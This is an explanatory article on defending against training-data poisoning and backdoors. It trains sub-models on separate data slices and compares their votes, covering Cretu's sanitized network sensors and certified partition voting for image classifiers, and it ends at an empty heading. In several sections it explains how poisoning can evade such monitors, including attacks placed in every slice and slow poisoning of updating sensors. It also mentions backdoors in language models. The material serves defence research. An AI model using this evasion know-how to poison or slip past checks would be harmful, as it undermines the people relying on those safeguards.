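# Models trained on different slices of data as checks on one another

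## How slicing the training data makes models disagree

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, usually too many for the people training it to read. One way to look for harmful or odd examples is to divide the data, train a separate model on each part and compare the models' answers. If only one or two parts contain such examples, the models trained on those parts should answer differently from the rest. Researchers have used this idea to clean the training data for intrusion detectors, protect image classifiers from sabotage and keep personal records private. Whether it works depends largely on how the harmful examples are spread across the parts, which the person dividing the data can partly control.

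### The terms

A *slice* is the part of the training data that one model in the group trains on. A company that splits a year of email by month has twelve slices. Slices are disjoint unless otherwise stated, so no two share an example. A *sub-model* is a model trained on one slice, such as a spam filter trained only on the March email. Other names for it include "micro-model" in *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues), "base classifier" in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), and "teacher" in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018).

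*Disagreement* is a measured difference between sub-models on the same input, as when eleven of the monthly filters pass a message and the March filter blocks it. Counting votes is the crudest measure. When models output probabilities, the spread of those probabilities gives more information. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a paper on telling real astronomical detections from artefacts, measures this spread by standard deviation. Other systems compare losses (how badly each model predicts a given example) or the models' internal parameters.

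*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training examples to change what the trained model does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US standards institute NIST, describes a real case in which attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter, so that later malicious messages would get through. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a backdoored image classifier might assign any picture with a small white square to a class the attacker chose. The classifier works normally on pictures without the square, so ordinary evaluation can miss the backdoor.

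*Hidden behaviour* is the wider term for any disposition, planted or accidental, that ordinary tests do not show. For example, a chest X-ray model that relies on one hospital's stamp in the corner of the film, and makes little use of the lungs, has a hidden behaviour that nobody planted. An *out-of-distribution input* is of a kind not represented in the training data, such as a photograph of a bus given to a model trained only on handwritten digits. Sub-models can disagree on such an input even though no slice contains bad data, because each has to extrapolate from different material.

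### Random and skewed slicing

*Random slicing* assigns examples to slices at random or by a hash, a fixed function that turns each example into an arbitrary-looking number, so every slice resembles the whole dataset. *Skewed slicing* deliberately makes the slices differ by assigning examples according to an attribute such as time, source, device or class. Cretu and colleagues split network traffic into stretches of a few hours because they expected any one attack to appear in only a few of them. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues group data by the device or account that supplied it, because an attacker can usually compromise only some of the sources.

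A toy example shows how much the choice of slices matters. A training set has 100,000 examples split into ten slices, and a model learns a planted behaviour once its training data include 30 poisoned examples. An attacker plants 100, so a single model trained on the whole set would easily learn the behaviour.

If a hash assigns the examples, each slice receives about 10 of the 100. The chance that any slice reaches 30 is below one in a million. No sub-model learns the behaviour, and all ten give the ordinary answer to an input with the trigger. The attack fails, but the votes contain no evidence of it.

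Suppose instead that the 100 poisoned examples all came from one website, and that the data is split by source, with one slice for each of ten websites. All 100 then fall in one slice, and only the sub-model trained on that slice learns the behaviour. On an input with the trigger, the vote splits nine to one.

If the attacker plants 400 examples, spread evenly over the websites and over the slices so that each slice gets 40, all ten sub-models learn the behaviour and give the same wrong answer. The vote is unanimous again, so it can't distinguish the poisoned dataset from a clean one.

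Random slicing dilutes an attack and skewed slicing concentrates it, but neither works when the attack is present throughout the data. Cretu and colleagues write that their assumptions break down when an attack persists through most of the training data, and Baracaldo and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot reach every data source. Unanimous agreement is weak evidence that the models are sound, both because an attack may have reached all of them and because separately trained models share many mistakes that no attacker planted.

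The dilution half of the argument assumes that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, determines whether a model learns the poisoned behaviour. A random slice contains fewer poisoned examples than the whole dataset but the same share of them: 100 in 100,000 and 10 in 10,000 are both 0.1%. If the share were what mattered, all ten sub-models would learn the behaviour. For language models, the number apparently matters, since Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the absolute number of poisoned documents, not their percentage, determined whether a backdoor took hold. This usually hurts defenders, because attackers don't need to add more poison as datasets grow, but it helps slicing work as a defence. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*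 (2024) also describes the benefit of partitioning as a limit on how many poisoned examples any one model in the group is trained on.

Real thresholds are less sharp than 30, and even in the toy version the sub-models can split with no clear majority to trust. With 300 poisoned examples assigned by hash, each slice gets 30 on average, but chance puts some slices above the threshold and some below, so roughly half the sub-models learn the behaviour. If the attacker's 400 examples are assigned by hash instead of evenly, there is about a three in ten chance that at least one slice gets fewer than 30, in which case the sub-model that stands out is the healthy one.

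Skewed slicing concentrates an attack only if the slices match how the attack entered the data. If the bad website had supplied its 100 examples at a steady rate over ten months, slicing by month would have put 10 in each slice, and no disagreement would have revealed the attack, just as with the hash. Skewed slicing also causes disagreements unrelated to any attack. A sub-model trained on a medical website and one trained on a cookery forum will disagree about many things, and someone has to distinguish those disagreements from one caused by an attack.

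### Four things to do with a disagreement

The simplest way to handle disagreement is a majority vote, in which the group's answer is the one most sub-models give. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) argues informally that if most of a large number of models trained on disjoint data make the same prediction, that prediction should not depend on any particular piece of the data. The paper was concerned with privacy, since an answer that does not depend on one person's record reveals little about it, but the same argument applies to poisoned data. Levine and Feizi turned it into a certificate, a proved lower bound on how many training examples must change before a given prediction can change.

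*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) states that such a guarantee requires the slice an example goes to not to depend on the other examples, so that tampering with one example disturbs only one slice. The slices don't have to be random, and slicing by source can meet the requirement. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, discusses a design that confines each source's data to its own sandbox, so that security depends on the share of bad sources rather than the amount of bad data. In the toy example, the one bad website could publish a million poisoned pages and still control only one vote in ten.

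A second use is to raise an alarm. The nine-to-one split that a voting system discards is the signal a monitor needs to detect, so the two uses favour different ways of slicing the data. Dilution fully succeeds for a voting system because the planted behaviour never appears, but that leaves a monitor with nothing to report. Someone who wants to know about attacks as well as survive them therefore has a reason to prefer skewed slices, even if accuracy falls somewhat.

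The group can also **abstain**, as it does in Papernot and colleagues' system when the sub-models reach no consensus. They chose this design because an answer without consensus reduces privacy more and is less likely to be right. Abstaining suits out-of-distribution inputs especially well, since there may be no correct answer for a majority to find (the digit classifier has no category for a bus). But an attacker too weak to win a vote may still be able to prevent consensus, making the system refuse inputs it should have handled.

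Finally, a disagreement can help **trace the cause to a slice**, because the investigator can search the slice that the outlying sub-model was trained on. A random slice is an arbitrary tenth of the data in which the investigator still has to find the poisoned examples, whereas slicing by source points to a particular website. Baracaldo and colleagues train one model with a group of data and another without it, and they suspect the group if leaving it out improves performance. *Poison Forensics* (2021) starts with an input that has already made the deployed model misbehave and looks for the subset of training data responsible. Investigators can then use provenance records, which log where each example came from, to identify who supplied that subset.

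In all of these uses, disagreement shows that something is common in a few slices and rare in the others, not that it is malicious. Many true and useful things are also common in only a few slices. If only one hospital in ten has treated a certain tropical disease, only that hospital's sub-model may recognise it, and a majority vote will overrule the correct diagnosis. Cretu and colleagues partly intend to exclude rare cases, because they want to remove irregular traffic from the training data whether or not it is an attack. A medical system could not discard rare cases so freely, since some of them are correct diagnoses.

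### Why overlapping samples and random seeds are not enough

Groups of models are much older than slicing, and the usual ways of building them do not confine each training example to one model. The best known is *bagging*. From a dataset of N examples, each model receives its own sample of N, drawn at random with replacement, so some examples repeat and others are left out. The chance that a given example appears at least once in a given sample is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which for large N is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, mention this figure as a drawback because each model misses over a third of the distinct examples. For someone defending against poisoned data, the problem is instead that a single poisoned example reaches, on average, about 63% of the models.

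In the toy example, each of ten bagged models would receive about 63 of the 100 poisoned examples, well over the threshold of 30, so all ten would learn the behaviour and agree. The examples came from one website, but this would not help, because the sampling mixes the sources together again. Smaller samples drawn without replacement help only if they are very small. Levine and Feizi point out that the size recommended for accuracy is half the dataset, and at that size one poisoned example affects half the models.

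Splitting the training data into more slices improves isolation but weakens each sub-model, because each one trains on a smaller fraction of the data.

The other common method trains every network on the full dataset and varies only the *random seed*, the number that fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used this method to measure uncertainty. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer and disagree on inputs far from the data, where their predictions depend more on the random initialisation. This makes the method sensible for finding out-of-distribution inputs but poor for finding poison, since every network trains on all 100 poisoned examples and they should therefore agree on the attacker's answer.

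Models trained on different slices often have different random seeds too. Levine and Feizi, for example, give each sub-model its own seed as well as its own slice to make the sub-models' outputs less correlated. Some of the disagreement in such a group therefore comes from the seeds, and a monitor has to distinguish it from disagreement caused by the data.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUC

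A monitor built on disagreement gives each item a score, such as the number of sub-models that disagree with the majority, and flags items that score at or above a threshold. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful items it flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

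Suppose three triggered inputs score 1, 3 and 4, and five harmless inputs score 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. A threshold of 2 catches two of the three triggered inputs and wrongly flags one of the five harmless ones, for a detection rate of 67% and a false alarm rate of 20%. A threshold of 1 catches all three triggered inputs but doubles the false alarm rate to 40%.

To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the *AUC* is the area under it. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. In the example there are 15 such pairs. The triggered inputs that score 3 and 4 have the higher score in all ten of their pairs. The one that scores 1 is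 higher in three pairs, tied in one and lower in one, so the AUC is 13.5 out of 15, or 0.90. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. A value well below 0.5 means that harmful items tend to cause *less* disagreement than harmless ones, as could happen if every sub-model had learned the same backdoor.

AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, and harmful items are usually rare. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and detects 90% of the harmful ones at a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve alarms are false. A second monitor could have the same AUC but detect almost none of the harmful requests at that false alarm rate.

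## Network sensors trained on three-hour slices of traffic

An early test of slicing came from network security. An *anomaly sensor* builds a model of a site's normal traffic and raises an alert on anything that differs too much from it. Unlike a signature detector, which searches for the byte patterns of known attacks, it can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. But the sensor has to learn from real traffic, which contains attacks. If an attack is in the training data, the sensor learns it as normal and raises no alert when the same attack returns.

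Cretu and colleagues worked on this problem in 2008 with 500 hours of traffic from three web servers at Columbia University. The recordings held about four million packets (the small units in which networks carry data), too many to label by hand. Instead, the group relied on attacks coming in bursts. A worm outbreak, for example, fades once administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines.

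The group tested two sensors, *Anagram* and *Payl*. *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (Ciocarlie, 2010), the doctoral thesis of the 2008 study's first author, who had published that study under the name Cretu, describes both in more detail. Anagram stores every n-gram, a run of n consecutive bytes, in its training traffic. It scores a new packet by the share of the packet's n-grams that are not in the store. Payl keeps the average frequency of each byte value for each packet length and measures how far a new packet's frequencies are from those averages. Both are simple statistical programs that read unencrypted traffic, which is now a small part of the web, so the study's design matters more today than its detection rates.

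A single copy of an attack packet in the training data is enough to poison Anagram, because all of that packet's n-grams go into the store and an identical packet later contains nothing new. Making the sensor more sensitive doesn't help, because it adds false alarms without catching the attack. Random slicing wouldn't help either. It worked in the earlier toy example only because poisoning a model there took 30 examples. If a hash scattered 100 copies of an attack packet over 100 slices, about 63 slices would receive at least one copy and be poisoned, so the method needs slices that keep the copies together.

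### Voting packets out of the training data

The procedure begins by cutting the traffic into slices of equal duration and training one sensor on each. With 300 hours of traffic and three-hour slices, this gives 100 sub-models. Each of them then tests every packet in a further 100 hours of traffic. The label L(j,i) is 0 if sub-model i classifies packet j as normal and 1 if it classifies the packet as abnormal. The packet's score is the weighted share of abnormal labels:

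SCORE(j) = (1/W) · Σ w(i) · L(j,i), where W is the sum of the weights w(i).

Simple voting gives every sub-model the same weight. Weighted voting weights each sub-model by the number of packets it was trained on, so one trained on a quiet night counts for less than one trained on a busy afternoon. Weighted voting worked slightly better.

A threshold V between 0 and 1 then divides the packets. Those that score V or less form the cleaned training set, and a new sensor trained on it, the *sanitized model*, monitors the network. A second sensor, the *abnormal model*, is trained on the packets that score above V. For Anagram, the group also deleted from the sanitized model any n-gram that occurred in the abnormal model.

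The finished system does not use the sub-models for detection, so it needs no more computation to run than a single sensor. Cretu and colleagues had the sub-models vote on separate traffic to represent a site that cannot store hundreds of hours of raw packets and has to keep only the much smaller sub-models. The sub-models could also have voted on the traffic they were trained on.

### What a low threshold tolerates and what it costs

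Suppose an attack appears in a share p of the slices. The sub-models trained on those slices label the attack packet normal, and the others all label it abnormal if the sensor works well. With equal weights, the packet's score is 1 − p. The vote removes the packet if 1 − p > V, that is, if p < 1 − V. The 2008 paper states the condition as 1 − V > Np, where Np is the largest share of sub-models that the operator expects any one attack to poison.

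With 100 sub-models, a threshold of V = 0.45 removes an attack that has poisoned up to 54 of them, and V = 0.15 removes one that has poisoned up to 84. The method doesn't need a majority of unpoisoned sub-models, because at the lower threshold 16 are enough to remove a packet.

The vote measures only how widespread a packet's content is, so it can also remove harmless traffic. At V = 0.15, a legitimate request stays in the training data only if at least 85 of the 100 sub-models accept it. A backup script that contacts the server once a week would appear in only one or two slices in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days. If its packets resembled nothing else on the site, they would score 0.98 or more, and the vote would remove them at any threshold in the range the group used. The finished sensor would then raise an alert every time the script ran. Rare requests that share most of their text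 with common ones are safer, because Anagram's own setting in these experiments allowed a packet to contain up to 40% unfamiliar n-grams.

In *Data Sanitization*, a 2007 workshop paper that preceded the main study, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues warned that removing rare but legitimate events could raise the false alarm rate. Some of what the vote removes is no loss, such as the random strings in web cookies, which carry no information about a site's normal traffic.

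### Results on three servers

Of the three servers, *www* hosted the computer science department's homepage, *www1* led to students' homepages, and *lists* ran the mailing lists. For each server, the researchers trained the sub-models on the first 300 hours of traffic, applied the vote to the next 100 to produce the sanitized model, and tested that model on the last 100. They then swapped the two 100-hour stretches and averaged the results.

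| Sensor and server | Detection rate without cleaning | Detection rate with cleaning | False alarm rate without cleaning | False alarm rate with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.76% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
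| Payl, lists | 64.19% | 86.54% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Anagram went from detecting none of the attack packets to detecting all of them. For comparison, the group trained Anagram on uncleaned traffic and added a model of known attacks built from the signatures of Snort, a widely used signature detector. Adding that model raised detection to only 17–20%.

Payl gained less because some attacks have byte frequencies close to those of ordinary traffic, so even a cleaner model of that traffic doesn't expose them. Before cleaning, Payl flagged 64% of harmless packets on lists, and the group traced many of these false alarms to Payl's averages for packets of length 161. The vote happened to remove the packets of that length, so Payl compared later ones with its averages for length 178 and raised far fewer false alarms. The drop probably owes more to this quirk of Payl than to the removal of attacks.

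Anagram's perfect detection rates apply only to four attacks on phpBB, a program for running web forums, because all the attack packets were instances of those four. The group counted any attack that nobody recognised as harmless traffic. They reported results for the values of V, between 0.15 and 0.45, that maximised detection, but an operator without labelled attacks can't choose V that way. In a separate test they injected several worms, including Code Red, into the traffic, and the sensors trained on sanitized data recognised every instance.

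On www1, three-hour slices worked best with Anagram, though at V = 0.45 any length from 3 to 12 hours did equally well. A sub-model trained on too short a slice doesn't learn normal traffic well, so it flags harmless packets. The false alarm rate also fell as more of the 100 sub-models voted.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

The test traffic on www1 contained about 775,000 packets, of which 99 were attack packets. At its false alarm rate of 0.10%, Anagram raised about 775 false alarms along with 99 true ones, so only one alarm in nine was real. The proportion was lower on www, where a false alarm rate of 0.34% on 656,000 packets produced about 2,230 false alarms and 70 true ones, or one real alarm in 33.

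The lists server received only 26,000 packets, so the same 0.10% false alarm rate as on www1 gives 26 false alarms against 81 attack packets. The sensor's detection and false alarm rates were identical on the two servers, so most alarms were false on www1 and true on lists only because attacks made up a larger share of traffic on lists.

Payl was not usable by this measure, because at a false alarm rate of 6.64% it would raise roughly 51,000 false alarms on www1 to catch 76 attack packets. In their 2007 paper, Cretu and colleagues reported 70,392 false alarms for what appears to be the same result, a rate of about 9%, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

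The group proposed sending the alarms to a machine instead of a person. A *shadow server* is a heavily monitored copy of the protected server that processes each suspicious packet and checks whether it does damage. One of the monitoring systems they considered makes a request take 44 times as long. If only 0.1% of requests go to the shadow server, the average request takes 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 44 = 1.043 times as long, a slowdown of about 4%. With Payl's false alarms, the average would be 3.9 times as long. The shadow server makes Anagram's 775 false alarms tolerable, but its monitoring can detect only certain classes of attack.

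### The attack present in every slice

Cretu and colleagues then tested the case their method could not handle by putting one packet of a phpBB attack called *mirela* into every slice and into the traffic that the sub-models voted on. They set V to 0.35. Anagram's detection rate, which had been 100% on all three servers, fell to 29% on www1, 38% on www and 36% on lists.

The threshold cannot prevent this because every sub-model has learned the packet as normal. The packet's score is therefore 0, and even V = 0 would keep it. The group planted only one of the four attacks, yet overall detection of attack packets fell by more than 60 percentage points. Either mirela accounted for most of the test packets, or attacks on the same forum software share so much text that sub-models that learn one as normal also miss the others.

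An operator watching the alerts would also have seen no sign of the failure, because false alarm rates stayed the same on two servers and fell from 0.13% to 0.10% on www1.

An attacker also doesn't need to reach every slice. At V = 0.35 with equally weighted sub-models, an attack gets through the vote once it has poisoned 65 of the 100 sub-models. For Anagram that could mean only 65 packets, timed to fall in different slices over 300 hours, plus a copy in the traffic that the sub-models vote on.

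An attack repeated over time defeats the sensor only if its content repeats too. In another test the group used CLET, a program that rewrites malicious code so that each copy has different bytes. They put 20 such samples into each of the 100 slices and another 100 into the traffic the sub-models voted on. On average, the sub-models flagged 82% of the n-grams in those 100 samples as abnormal. Every sub-model rejected every sample, and the finished sensor performed as if the samples had never been there. Attackers usually vary their code to evade signatures, but here the variation stopped the sub-models from learning the attack, so an attacker who wanted to poison this system would do better to send the same packet repeatedly.

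### Sharing models of abnormal traffic between sites

A server that receives the same attack every three hours has no local evidence that the attack is abnormal, but another server might. Cretu and colleagues therefore proposed that sites exchange their abnormal models, so that each can delete from its own sanitized model whatever the others have identified as abnormal. In effect, this divides the data by site as well as by time. An attack spread evenly over time at one site may still be concentrated at certain sites.

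Sites share abnormal models because normal traffic varies too much between sites to be a useful guide. The group tried two ways of using these models. In the *direct* method, a site removes from its sanitized model every n-gram that also appears in a remote abnormal model. In the *indirect* method, it discards the training packets that a remote abnormal model recognises and retrains the sanitized model.

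To test this, they poisoned one server at a time with each of the four attacks and gave it the abnormal models from the other two servers. Average detection on the poisoned servers was between 45% and 52%. Both methods restored it to 100% on all three servers.

The two methods differed in what else they removed. On www1, the poisoned model contained about 1.16 million n-grams. The direct method deleted 64,777 of them, more than 5%, while the indirect method deleted 231. Most of the n-grams the direct method removed were presumably ordinary on www1 but unusual elsewhere. Its false alarm rate rose accordingly, from 0.10% to 0.24% on www1 and from 0.27% to 0.71% on www. With the indirect method, the rate stayed level or fell. The indirect method was much slower, taking 11 to 33 minutes per server compared with 14 to 26 seconds for the direct method.

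The group assumed in their test that the attack had failed to poison the other two sites. They argue that an attacker would need a lot of resources to run the same campaign against every collaborator at once. That seems reasonable for a large and varied set of sites, but less so for three servers in one department. They did not measure how recovery changes as more sites are poisoned. If every site has learned the attack as normal, no site has it in an abnormal model, so the exchange provides nothing useful.

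Sharing also requires trust. A hostile member could send an "abnormal" model built from another site's ordinary traffic, causing that site's sensor to raise alarms on its own users. The 2008 paper leaves this problem to future work, and Ciocarlie assumes that the collaborating sites trust each other fully. The thesis also suggests, but does not test, a defence that needs no partners. A site would send a random sample of training packets to the shadow server and rebuild the sub-models if an attack turned up.

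### Later work by the group

The 2008 results depended on settings found by trial and error. In 2009 Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues showed how to set both the slice length and V from unlabelled traffic (*Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*).

To set the slice length, their program reads the traffic in ten-minute windows. For each window, it divides the number of new n-grams by the number of distinct n-grams seen since the slice began. This ratio starts high and levels off as the site's usual content repeats. Once the curve is nearly flat, the program closes the slice and starts another. The average slice was 2 hours 22 minutes on www1 and 2 hours 20 minutes on lists, not far from the three hours found by hand.

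To choose V, the program ignores packets that every sub-model accepts, since any threshold would keep them. Let p(V) be the share of the remaining packets that a threshold V would keep, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The program picks the V that maximizes p(V) − V, where a small threshold already keeps most of these packets. If p(V) rises in step with V, no threshold separates the packets into two groups, and the program can report that the method isn't working on this data. This gave V = 0.35 for www1 and V = 0.02 for lists.

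With both settings automatic, Anagram on lists still caught 100% of attack packets at a false alarm rate of 0.10%. On www1, detection fell to 92.92% and the false alarm rate rose to 0.16%, or about 1,240 false alarms in a test of the same size. These figures are better estimates of what an operator could have expected than the 2008 ones, because nobody used the answers to choose the settings.

In the same paper, Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues kept the sensor up to date by adding a sub-model for each new slice and dropping the oldest, with 25 voting at any time. On traffic recorded months later, a sensor that never updated raised alerts on about 7% of packets, while the updating sensor's alert rate fell back below 1% after it adapted. But a patient attacker can exploit the updating, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a legitimate change from an attack that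 slowly enters most of the sub-models. With 25 equally weighted sub-models and V = 0.35, an attack survives the vote once it is in 17 slices, or about two days of traffic.

In *Cross-domain Collaborative Anomaly Detection*, Boggs, Hiremagalore and colleagues tested the sharing idea on live traffic in late 2010. They ran time-sliced Anagram sensors on web servers at Columbia and George Mason universities for eight weeks, then added a third server for three more weeks. Their system reported a request as an attack only if sensors at two or more servers had flagged something similar. A strange request seen at only one server was probably just rare, whereas attackers tend to try the same exploit on many servers.

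This cut the number of distinct alerts a person at Columbia would have had to read from about 83 a day to about 4. After a week in which the system learned to ignore whatever it had already reported, the false alarm rate was 0.03% of the requests it examined. These were only the requests that carried text supplied by the user, a small part of all traffic. Nobody could measure the detection rate because there was no independent list of the attacks. The system was also designed to ignore attacks aimed at a single server.

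The remaining false alarms came from software that more than one server encountered. A plug-in for Internet Explorer sent an unusual request to whatever site its user visited, and rarely used administration pages of the blogging program WordPress looked abnormal wherever it was installed. When the group required three servers to agree, no false alarms remained after the settling-in period in the December data, but the number of distinct attacks detected fell from 89 to 8. One of the three servers had little traffic, so these results are weak evidence about a larger network.

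*FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) applies the same kind of vote to mislabelled fraud data, without assuming that each kind of fraud stays within a few slices. It credits the 2008 study with what seems to be the first use of such a vote in network intrusion detection. Temporal Aggregation, a later method that also slices data by time, still assumes that poison is limited in time. Choosing a threshold remains hard. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that most robust methods for sensors of this kind still need to know in advance what share of the training data is contaminated.

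## Image classifiers trained on disjoint partitions, with a provable vote

Cretu and colleagues measured how well their cleaned sensors caught four known attacks, but they could not guarantee anything about other attacks. Many defences against poisoned data share this weakness, and attackers have repeatedly found ways round them. In 2020 Levine and Feizi sought to prove a guarantee that holds for every attack up to a certain size, whatever the poisoned examples look like. Their method, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), trains image classifiers on random slices of the data and takes a vote. The guarantee comes from the vote margin, the number of votes for the winning class minus the number for the runner-up.

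### How a vote margin becomes a certificate

The attacker in this analysis can insert and delete training examples, and the size of an attack is the total number of insertions and deletions. Altering an image counts as two changes because it amounts to deleting the old version and inserting the new one.

A hash assigns each training image to one of k slices. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. With k = 250, an image whose pixel values sum to 100,003 goes to slice 3. The slice depends only on the image, as the guarantee requires.

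A separate neural network then trains on each slice. Training has to be deterministic, meaning the same slice always produces the same network. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images in each slice before training and use the slice's number as the random seed.

To classify a new image x, all k sub-models vote and the class with the most votes wins, even if it has no majority. A tie goes to the class with the lower number. If n(c) is the number of votes for the winning class c, the certificate for x is

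ρ(x) = ⌊ ( n(c) − max [ n(c′) + t(c′) ] ) / 2 ⌋,

where the maximum runs over every other class c′, t(c′) is 1 if c′ has a lower number than c and 0 otherwise, and the outer brackets mean rounding down. The theorem states that no attack of size ρ(x) or less can change the answer for x.

Each inserted or deleted example belongs to only one slice. The other k − 1 slices are unchanged and, because training is deterministic, produce the same sub-models and votes. One change to the data therefore alters at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the margin by two, so r changes cut it by at most 2r. The winner stays the same as long as 2r is no larger than the margin, or the margin minus one if the runner-up would win a tie.

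Suppose 250 sub-models cast 140 votes for class 3, 60 for class 7 and 50 for other classes. The margin is 80, so the certificate is 40. After 40 changes, the worst possible count is 100 to 100, and class 3 wins the tie because it has the lower number. If the runner-up were class 1 instead, class 1 would win that tie, so the certificate would be ⌊(140 − 61)/2⌋ = 39.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash and chooses which slices to poison, for example by brightening a pixel until an image lands in the intended slice. The proof already assumes the worst case, in which every poisoned example lands in a different slice and is enough by itself to change the vote of the sub-model trained on that slice.

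### Results on digits, photographs and traffic signs

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three standard datasets: MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (39,209 German traffic signs in 43 classes). The table gives the largest attack size at which the method both correctly classifies and certifies at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Slices | Images per slice | Attack size certified for half of test images | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one sub-model |
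|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

With 3,000 slices, each MNIST sub-model is trained on about two examples of each digit and is wrong half the time, yet the vote is right 93% of the time. This is because the wrong votes are split among nine digits, so the correct digit usually still gets the most votes.

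A certificate cannot exceed k/2, which requires a unanimous vote, so a larger guarantee needs more slices. But more slices help only while the sub-models can still learn the task. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 slices to 250 raises the limit from 25 to 125 but lowers the certificate achieved from 9 to 5, because sub-models trained on 200 images each disagree too often. The guarantees are small relative to the datasets. Nine images are 0.018% of CIFAR-10's training set, and the 509 images certified on MNIST are 0.85% of its training set.

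Each certificate covers one test image. An attacker who can make ten changes may be able to flip the prediction for any one of many CIFAR-10 images but not for all of them at once, since different images may require different poison. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) computes how many predictions across a set of test inputs stay correct when the attacker has one budget for the whole set, and extends the calculation to generated text.

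Levine and Feizi also considered a weaker attacker who can change labels but not images, such as a dishonest worker at a labelling firm. Every sub-model can then safely learn visual features from all the images without their labels. It uses the labels in its own slice only to connect those features to classes. The slices follow the sorted order of the unlabelled images, so changing a label never moves an image to another slice.

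With 1,000 slices of 50 labels each, the vote is certified against 392 label flips for half of the CIFAR-10 test images and is still 89% accurate. The corresponding figures are 645 flips on MNIST and 176 on traffic signs. But the guarantee covers only labels. An attacker who could alter the images might corrupt the shared features and so affect all 1,000 sub-models at once.

### Getting more out of the same votes

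DPA's certificate is pessimistic because it treats every slice as equally valuable to the attacker and ignores the sub-models that vote for neither of the top two classes. Later work tried to correct both problems.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, let the slices overlap to address their unequal value. They hash the data into k·d small buckets and send each bucket to d of k·d sub-models. Each sub-model still trains on about 1/k of the data, but a poisoned example now reaches d sub-models, which may vote differently. Suppose d is 4, and the four sub-models that share a bucket cast two votes for the winner, one for the runner-up and one for a third class. Poisoning that bucket can reduce the winner's margin over the runner-up by at most 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5 votes, compared with 8 under a blanket worst-case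 assumption. To compute the certificate, they add up the buckets' maximum margin reductions, largest first, until the total covers the margin.

At the attack sizes where it helped most, this certified about 3 to 5 percentage points more of the test images than DPA did, with the same accuracy on clean data. It requires training d times as many networks.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the ignored sub-models by adding a second round, in which every sub-model votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. In the worked example, the 50 sub-models that had voted for other classes choose between classes 3 and 7. If they split 30 to 20, the count becomes 170 to 80, the margin grows from 80 to 90, and the certificate can rise from 40 to 45.

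It doesn't always rise, because a two-round election gives the attacker more options. An attacker can win votes for the runner-up, push two other classes past the winner in the first round, or take votes from the runner-up so that a third class, which does better head to head against the winner, reaches the second round instead. Rezaei and colleagues compute the smallest successful attack on each round and certify the smaller number. Training takes no more computation than for DPA. On CIFAR-10 with 250 slices, it took about 3 hours on one graphics card, against 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

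The run-off's best results came from an anonymous reviewer's suggestion to train several copies of each sub-model on the same slice with different seeds and average their scores before the vote. With 50 slices of CIFAR-10 and 32 copies, the run-off certified 47.6% of test images against 20 changes, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation with d = 32. With 16 copies, it certified only 27.5%. On traffic signs, doubling the copies from 16 to 32 changed the result by less than half a point at the same attack size. Nothing in the method explains the 20-point jump on CIFAR-10, so the 27.5% figure is safer to rely on.

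### Counting months instead of examples

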